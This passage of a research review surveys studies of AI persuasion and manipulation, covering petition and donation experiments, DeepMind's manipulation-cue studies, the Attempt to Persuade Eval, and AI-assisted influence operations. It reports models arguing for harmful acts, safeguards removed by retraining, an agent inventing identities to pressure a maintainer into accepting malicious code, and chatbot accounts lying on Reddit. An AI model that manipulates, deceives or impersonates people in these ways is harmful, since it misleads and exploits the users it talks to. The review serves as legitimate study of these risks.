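In the first experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than a control group that had discussed something neutral. They also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, participants were 19.7 points more likely to sign than the control group, which means about one extra person in five signed.

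Some of this effect may come from spending seven minutes on the subject rather than from anything the model did well. But conversation also had a larger effect than information cards in Akbulut and colleagues' petition test.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight instructions in the second. With so few points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so a moderate relationship is still possible in either experiment.

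Telling the model to present facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective way to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Telling it to help people plan when and how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and letting it choose freely among all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the changes in opinion and in petition signing involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already agrees with a cause can't rise much further on an attitude scale but may still need prompting to sign. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would miss a model's ability to mobilise existing supporters.

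In the fourth experiment with human experts, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

Claude increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the canvassers' effect has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the bottom of that range and about 2 at the top.

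The donations came out of a £1 bonus that participants had just received. During its years of real fundraising, AppcoUK collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving away part of a bonus is a real decision, but it is weak evidence of who could persuade someone to give £36.50 of their own money.

It is also unclear why Claude did so much better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan a donation, but these ratings may just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Information density explains the gap in opinions well, but the petition experiments suggest that facts about an issue do little to make people act. The researchers did not include a slower, briefer Claude in the donation experiment, so the cause remains unknown.

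### Volunteers, paid attention and time

Participants in the British experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and those in the expert study earned about £12 an hour. They had volunteered, and people who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger may respond differently. Within the sample, the AI had an advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined.

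Paying participants also guaranteed their attention. In the opinion experiments that compared models with human experts, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend on a political message they did not ask for. Participants heard only one side, from someone they had never met, whereas a friend or a family doctor might persuade them with far fewer facts.

Most of the results rely on self-reports, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Follow-up surveys help because the urge to please should not last for months. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

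Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, surveying 2,782 participants from the first three expert experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

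A single conversation therefore still has a small effect on opinions after most of a year. People who use chatbots may have hundreds of conversations in that time. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up, or whether each new attempt mostly restores what has faded since the last one.

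## Measuring manipulation and the willingness to attempt it

A persuasion effect measures how much people's views changed, but not how the chatbot changed them. Suppose two chatbots each raise support for a new bypass by 10 points. One goes through the traffic counts and the cost, while the other tells residents that the next accident in the village will be their fault. A comparison with a control group gives the same result for both. Fact-checking might not distinguish them either, because a chatbot can persuade people through guilt without making a false claim. Persuasion effects also miss failed attempts, since a chatbot that tries to frighten people into agreeing and fails scores zero, the same as one that never tried.

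An evaluator interested in manipulation therefore also has to measure what the model does. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the model's behavior and its influence in the same experiments, so they could check whether more manipulation went with more influence.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-working sites. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between a fast-acting food supplement and a gentler one with fewer risks.

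Participants gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and then joined one of three groups at random. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Another group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not told to use those techniques, and was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The remaining group read six cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments compare talking to the model with reading one-sided material, rather than with receiving no persuasion at all.

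Participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as changing sides if their final answer crossed the midpoint. Those who already leaned the same way counted as more convinced if they moved at least half the remaining distance to 100, for instance from 60 to 80. Participants then decided whether to make a free commitment, such as signing a petition, and whether to put part of a bonus towards a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

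The paper reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of each group that responded:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model with orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: more convinced | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
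| Finance: more convinced | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: more convinced | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

To measure the model's behaviour, the researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group, doubt about other people or institutions, doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They used a language model to check every reply in the policy studies for these cues. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal.

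Tripling the rate of manipulative replies changed the policy results little. The two versions were within 4 percentage points of each other on every policy outcome, and none of the differences was significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how much it achieves.

The data are still consistent with a small benefit from manipulation. For changing sides on policy, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better for the version told to manipulate. That version also did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes, including two about seeking professional advice that are not in the table. Three of the twelve differences were statistically significant, one in finance and two in health.

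The biggest gap was in health, where instructions to manipulate raised the share of people changing sides by 14 points. The researchers did not count cues there because they had validated their judge only on policy conversations. Something other than manipulation may also explain the gap. Participants rated the version told to manipulate as more helpful and more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8). The other version did no better than the cards. The researchers suspect that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to its instructions, and that the cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

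Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. But the researchers did not assign these cues at random. A model may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The cue counts are also rough. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 in a small sample of the difficult cases, and experts' agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure because the same judge produced both.

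Neither figure measures how often Gemini manipulates people unprompted, since both versions had a hidden goal. A closer measure comes from conversations with simulated users in which the model's only task was to help the user decide, where 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. With hidden goals, the rates with simulated users were 22.3% and 64.5%, more than double those with real people, so evaluators should be careful about using simulated users for such counts.

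Akbulut and colleagues also warn that results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy studies, for example, they were more willing to sign and to give money, although fewer became more convinced. These comparisons pool the people who read cards with those who talked to the model, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign or give, not how susceptible they are to AI.

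### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model could talk volunteers into terrorism. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues published in June 2025, therefore uses no human participants. It covers 600 claims in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control of AI, and calls for plainly harmful acts such as torture. The researchers generated the claims automatically and checked them by hand. They wanted the claims to range from fact to opinion and to vary in how much it would matter if people believed them.

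The tested model is instructed to persuade a user of one claim. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the claim is at most 20 out of 100, and the two talk for three rounds. Another model classifies each message as an attempt to persuade if it appears intended to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes or intends to do. A separate check identifies refusals.

This judgement is easier than spotting manipulation, and the scoring is more reliable. The judge matched the majority view of three researchers on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about harmful acts. Kowal and colleagues also gave the same GPT-4o conversations about harmful acts to five judges, whose estimates of the rate of attempts ranged from 56% to 65%.

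Every model argued for the harmless claims, but they differed in how often they argued for the harmful acts. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused all 100 direct requests for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to ignore its safeguards, it tried in at least 93% of cases for every type of harmful act.

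Developers responded to these results. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme claims. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the test, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also made far fewer attempts at such persuasion.

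The improvement at Google did not last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful acts, but Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly before answering. On its high reasoning setting, the rate fell to about 25%. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. A score for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore hard to interpret without the reasoning setting, and one model passing the test is weak evidence that the next release will pass. All three companies have since released newer models.

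Models that anyone can download are a further concern because users can keep running old versions. In *reproducing farais study on llms*, Begmuratov repeated part of the test on four such models in January 2026. The models argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases.

### Whether a failed attempt matters

Kowal and colleagues argue that measuring only success misses much of the risk. An argument that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable or leave a doubt that a survey does not detect, and even failed manipulation does process harm. When the topic is terrorism, even a tiny success rate could be disastrous, and no experiment could ethically measure it. Future models will probably also be more persuasive, so if a model is willing to manipulate people but does it badly, its successors may do it well.

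An experiment may also find no increase in success because it was too small. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, with no evidence of greater success. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing a participant's mind had on average more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the result was compatible with either a large increase or none.

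However, an attempt to persuade does not show that a model can persuade, and as Akbulut and colleagues point out, a model's text alone cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The Attempt to Persuade Eval gives a weak paragraph and a brilliant one the same score. All the models it tested scored 100% on harmless claims, though they surely differed in skill. Their willingness to attempt persuasion also depends on safeguards that a determined user can remove, as retraining GPT-4o showed.

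The risk of manipulation depends on both how often a model attempts it and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose one model agrees to 90% of requests to radicalise someone and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, while a more skilled model agrees to only 5% but succeeds once in fifty. Out of a thousand requests, the first model would radicalise 0.9 people on average and the second would radicalise 1. Counting only attempts would make the first model look 18 times as dangerous, while measuring only the success rate would make the second look 20 times as dangerous.

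The Attempt to Persuade Eval is therefore a good test of whether a safeguard works, but a poor measure of how persuasive a model is.

### Influence that nobody requested

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 600 claims without telling it to persuade anyone. It argued for the conspiracy theories in 23% of cases and never for the plainly harmful acts. After they trained it on about 1,000 truthful arguments about uncontroversial subjects, it argued for the conspiracy theories in 59% of cases and for the harmful acts in 4%.

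A company that trains a model to sell products or encourage exercise might therefore make it more likely to argue for things the company never intended. But Chang and colleagues tested only one small model, and every simulated user began by disagreeing with the claim, so a model that had merely become more argumentative would also score higher. Another method, adjusting the model's internal activity to give it an evil, flattering or fact-inventing personality, did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade.

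*Spontaneous Persuasion* ran a broader test using everyday conversations. It took 40 popular questions from four Reddit communities, including ones on mental health and politics, and used them to start simulated conversations with five models. A language model then searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 replies that people had posted to the same questions.

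The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques is very broad. The most common was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of people's. People used negative emotion and personal testimony more than the models did. Encouragement counts as a technique, and so does telling a depressed student that millions of others have felt the same. Most of this is ordinary good advice, and the paper cautions that finding a technique does not show that a message persuades. Because the measure flags nearly every reply, evaluators also can't use it to identify which models are more worrying.

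When explicitly told to persuade, the models used selective framing more often, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. That drop might be a better sign of one-sided persuasion than the total number of techniques.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for narrower behaviours, such as unrequested flattery, hooks to prolong a conversation, and offering the model as a replacement for human company. They used 969 opening messages, a third written by real ChatGPT users and the rest adapted by language models from real ones. They checked each reply only for the behaviours the message was likely to provoke. The violation rate ranged from 67.3% for xAI's Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 28.6%, although it scored higher than Grok-4.7 on general ability tests.

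This design can reveal differences between models and uses more realistic messages than most designs do. Huang and colleagues selected messages that had already provoked the behaviours in older models, so the rates do not show how often the behaviours occur in daily use. They also did not measure whether users became more attached or talked for longer.

A model may also try to influence people because doing so helps it complete another task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in August 2026 that during a cybersecurity test, an AI agent invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not yet sure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

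### Effects that last and spread

Most of these studies stop when the conversation ends. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the effects of manipulation last and whether people pass them on. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks in which an AI gave advice. Some of the advice was neutral, and the rest appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a vulnerability score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral advice.

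That immediate comparison is the strongest part of the study because each person saw every type of advice and the order varied. But some of the statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives the correlation between manipulation strength and vulnerability score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It also reports an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41, but the accompanying test result implies about 0.19.

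The evidence that the effects last is weaker. Asif and colleagues followed up with participants after a day and after a week. At one week, their persistence index was 0.61 for appeals to authority, but it was 0.32 even for neutral advice, which involved no manipulation, so the index cannot be the share of the effect that remained. Everyone had also seen every type of advice, so a general change such as lower trust in AI could not be traced to any one type. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-ups of a month or more are much better evidence on how long persuasion lasts, though they did not separate manipulation from honest argument.

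To study whether influence spreads, Asif and colleagues showed participants excerpts from earlier participants' accounts of their decisions. They derived their cross-influence score of 0.37 from the weights a statistical model placed on the links between participants, which can be above zero even if nobody influenced anybody. A direct test would randomly assign new participants to read accounts from people who had received either manipulative or neutral advice, and compare the two groups' decisions.

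## Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to the world

Nearly every experiment on AI persuasion uses participants who have agreed to read or talk. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people's attention, and sceptics think AI persuasion mostly fails at this point. They accept that models persuade people who listen, and even beat expert human persuaders in text chats, but they doubt that this gives anyone much influence over the public.

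### Attention as the scarce resource

Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuading people the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon expects these limits to apply to good uses of persuasion too, such as helping people quit smoking.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their opinions strongly, and trust the AI by default. A political canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they close the door.

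Weakly held opinions and attention are separate issues. If people who ignore chatbots are also harder to persuade, a campaign that pays for more attention will reach people whom its chatbot is less likely to persuade.

Some direct evidence shows how rarely people accept an invitation to talk to an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 (about 1.2%) typed at least one message and 73 (about 0.9%) typed at least two. The agents in the AI Village had similar trouble finding human viewers.

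### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used these figures to estimate the cost of persuasion, including the cost of reaching people. They followed the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Their calculation amounts to:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / (effect in the experiment × share of that effect that survives outside it)

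Two experiments with 10,417 participants compared the persuasiveness of Claude models with that of a video or campaign advertisements. In the first, people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about charging undocumented immigrants the lower college fees that local residents pay, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case for it. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. In the second, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet across three policies.

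For their cost estimates, the researchers used the 5-point effect that remained after a month:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share of effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta users without payment | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

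The arithmetic is correct (Simon quotes the range as $48 to $75), but the result depends heavily on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's laboratory effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest because effects in field studies are often tiny and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. For the chatbots, they assumed the whole effect would survive.

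If 14% of the effect survived outside the laboratory, as the median expert estimated, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. This assumes a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign practitioners told the researchers was typical in 2024. Google's own data suggested a price of $2.70 to $8.10, which would bring the cost per persuaded voter down to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived.

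With advertising at $50 per thousand views, even the cheapest chatbot is more cost-effective only if it keeps at least 48 times as large a share of its laboratory effect in the real world as the advertisement does. Chatbots may keep a larger share, because people who choose to chat are paying attention, while people watching a YouTube advertisement are usually waiting for something else, but 48 times is a lot to assume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and report that people on Prolific seemed easier to persuade or engage than those they recruited through Meta. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method.

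The study is better evidence of how much attention matters. Under the researchers' assumptions, a conversation has 100 times the effect of an advertisement. But fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the paid invitation had even a two-message conversation, which cancels the advantage. For every million people who see an advertisement, the chatbot would persuade about 440 and the YouTube video about 500. If 14% of the video's effect carried over, rather than 1%, it would persuade 7,000.

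Prolific is cheaper but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

In these estimates, a "persuaded voter" is someone who came to support a policy, and changing someone's choice of candidate may be harder. But chatbots could also be more persuasive than those in the study, which were told to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. Later experiments found that providing lots of facts worked better. If a newer model doubled the lasting effect, the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $24 and $37.

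### A text campaign, stage by stage

A few campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Suppose a campaign with those rates texts 100,000 people. About 1,700 reply, and between 170 and 340 have a long conversation. If a long conversation raises the candidate's share of the vote among those people by 3 percentage points, which is an assumption, the campaign gains 5 to 10 votes from them. Changing one stage at a time shows where the rest are lost:

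| Change | Votes from long conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 5–10 |
| Persuasion effect doubles to 6 points | 10–20 |
| Everyone who replies stays for a long conversation | 51 |
| Every long conversation wins a vote | 170–340 |
| Everyone who gets a text replies | 300–600 |

The total is the product of the rates at each stage, so doubling any one rate doubles the total. But the reply rate has by far the most room to rise. Even a persuader who won a vote in every long conversation would gain fewer votes than an ordinary persuader who got a reply from everyone. A human texter with half the AI's persuasive effect would win only 3 to 5 fewer votes per 100,000 people, so a large advantage in the laboratory can make very little difference to a campaign.

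Counting only conversations of an hour or more probably understates the total. Typical conversations in the large British experiments lasted 9 to 14 minutes, so a voter who stopped after 20 minutes may have had more exposure than most participants. If half of the people who replied stayed long enough for a 3-point effect, the campaign would gain about 25 votes. But an hour of texting can include long gaps, so it may involve less attention than its length suggests.

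The model's main advantage may be its cost. If each text costs 2 cents and each conversation costs 5 cents, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the campaign pays $2,000 for texts and $85 for conversations, or roughly $200 to $410 per vote. Hour-long conversations would cost more than 5 cents, but paying people $20 an hour to hold them one at a time would take at least 170 to 340 hours and cost $3,400 to $6,800.

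Because the conversations are cheap, a campaign can hold far more of them than its staff could. Texting 10 million people at the same rates would bring in 510 to 1,020 votes for about $210,000, which would matter only in a very close race. Texting the same 100,000 people ten times would help less than reaching new people, since many who ignored the first message would ignore the tenth or block the number.

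Repetition costs much less when delivery is nearly free, as it can be for someone who runs fake social media accounts. If texts were free and reply rates stayed the same, the votes in this example would cost only $8 to $17 each. A campaign could then tolerate very low success rates, but it would still need an enormous audience.

### The evidence from the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues more broadly that if AI persuasion worked, its effects should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing towards the party using it, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, the Republicans lost heavily, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Campaigns also acknowledged that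 the advertisements were not very effective.

Election results measure persuasion only crudely. There was no matching election without the advertisements, so the Republicans might have lost by more if they had not run them. Only late persuasion could help a party beat its polls, because an October poll would already count anyone who changed their mind in September. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as when pollsters misjudge who will vote.

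Even a large effect could have been hard to detect. At the $100 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for conventional advertising, $187 million would persuade about 1.9 million people. That is less than 2% of an electorate of 100 million, and a four-point polling error in the other direction could easily hide it. Conventional advertisements might also have done just as well for the same money, so the useful comparison is between the two kinds of advertisement, AI-generated and conventional, which the election result doesn't provide.

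The advertisements also made little use of what models do best in experiments, which is to answer a particular person at length with many facts. The text-message chatbots came closer to this, but few campaigns used them. Their effect, at 5 to 10 votes per 100,000 people, would have been too small to detect in the election results even if every conversation had worked as well as in the laboratory. The midterms are therefore good evidence that campaigns did not gain a decisive advantage from AI, but weak evidence about how persuasive the models are.

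### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Researchers can also look for effects in covert influence operations, because the people behind them have strong motives and few scruples. Investigators often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It measures how far a campaign's material has spread beyond where it began.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
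|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations that had used its models, and none rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Tadepalli points out that many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

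Some later campaigns were little more successful. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a China-linked campaign against American data centres beyond the campaign's own activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with an elaborate website but apparently small audiences. The institute's operators listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

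In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had reached further than earlier ones. OpenAI rated the campaign from Russia 5 and the one from Iran 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appeared to control a research centre through an invented director called Mia Clark, and its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The group also spread fake audio, including a clip in which a supposed water company employee in Bolivia said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied this.

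The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a local newspaper confirmed one event. After Polish media covered it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who support Bandera from entering the country. The politician's public response made the operation the widest-reaching that OpenAI had found.

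The scale measures how far material spreads, and one prominent person can raise a campaign's category, so a rating of 5 does not mean that the campaign changed many minds. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against trusting the operators' claims of impact.

The rating also doesn't show how persuasive ChatGPT was. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators used it mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for some fake documents and audio scripts, but the research centre's staff produced much of its published material.

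AI contributed more directly to the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven false names. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. But Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

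The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which almost nobody noticed. OpenAI rated the commenting at 2 and the articles at 4. The operators and the AI tool were the same in both cases, but the articles appeared in established outlets that already had readers. OpenAI also found that, across the 30 operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

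This supports Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck, but also shows a way around it. Fluent writing helped the Iranian operators win over a few editors, who then gave them access to an audience. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

### How AI changes the work behind a campaign

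Renée DiResta, who researches online propaganda, studies how AI helps the people who produce it. OpenAI's summary of a 2023 paper she co-wrote says that language models could make influence operations cheap enough for new groups to run and could help existing ones expand. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes uses beyond writing posts. Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, has used it to produce articles.

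Simon and Tadepalli could accept all of this, because DiResta considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion. But a test of how well a model argues would miss most of these uses. Senator Mark Warner similarly says in a Bloomberg report, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), that the tools can help foreign actors plan operations and choose audiences.

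Some operators have begun to automate entire influence campaigns. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts, fill them with posts and coordinate the messages. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, usually with the safeguards switched off. Officials described the campaigns as crude.

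*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), written a few weeks later, nevertheless found no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. The two accounts may be compatible, because Schroeder and colleagues reserve the term "swarm" for systems that persist and adapt as well as coordinate, and a few hundred crude agents may not meet that definition.

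A campaign can also succeed without changing what anyone believes. Linvill and a colleague, Patrick Warren, studied 11 false stories that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted about the wealth of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the new word, before and after the story appeared. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that, on average, about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the following week concerned the planted story.

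This measures attention, which most reports on influence operations do not. It cannot show how many people believed the stories, because a post mocking a story counts the same as one repeating it. Storm-1516 usually relied on influencers to spread its stories, so the 8% also does not measure what a language model would add. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be powerful in itself, because policymakers may take the conversation as a sign of what the public thinks.

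Chatbots offer propagandists another way around the attention problem, because people come to them with questions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Before the midterms, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This one case does not show how many users saw the false answers or that the method works reliably.

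### Whether experiments understate what models can do

Laboratory results may also understate real influence, although most objections so far have been that they overstate it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that practical and ethical limits keep experimenters from getting models to perform at their best. Published research also tends to test models that are no longer the newest.

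Linch's main example is ChangeMyView, the Reddit community on which OpenAI based its former persuasion test. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile on that test. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the live forum, the same model's accounts reached about the 98th percentile for changing users' minds. The AI lied freely, posing at different times as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An ethical experiment would forbid lies like these, which a malicious campaign would allow.

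The gap between the two percentiles is hard to interpret, because only the Zurich figure depends on whether anyone changed their mind, and the human comparison groups differed. The Zurich experiment also had no version in which the AI had to be honest, so nobody can tell how much the lies helped. Because people on ChangeMyView have invited the argument, the experiment provides little evidence that models can find willing listeners, but it is evidence that they may persuade such listeners better than laboratory tests suggest.

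Linch gives more weight to the apparent weakness of AI persuasion in the world than to the experiments, and places current models somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is consistent with the finding that models beat expert debaters in chats, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes holding attention, building relationships and influencing crowds, and a system that excels at argument can be mediocre at these.

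### What missing effects can prove

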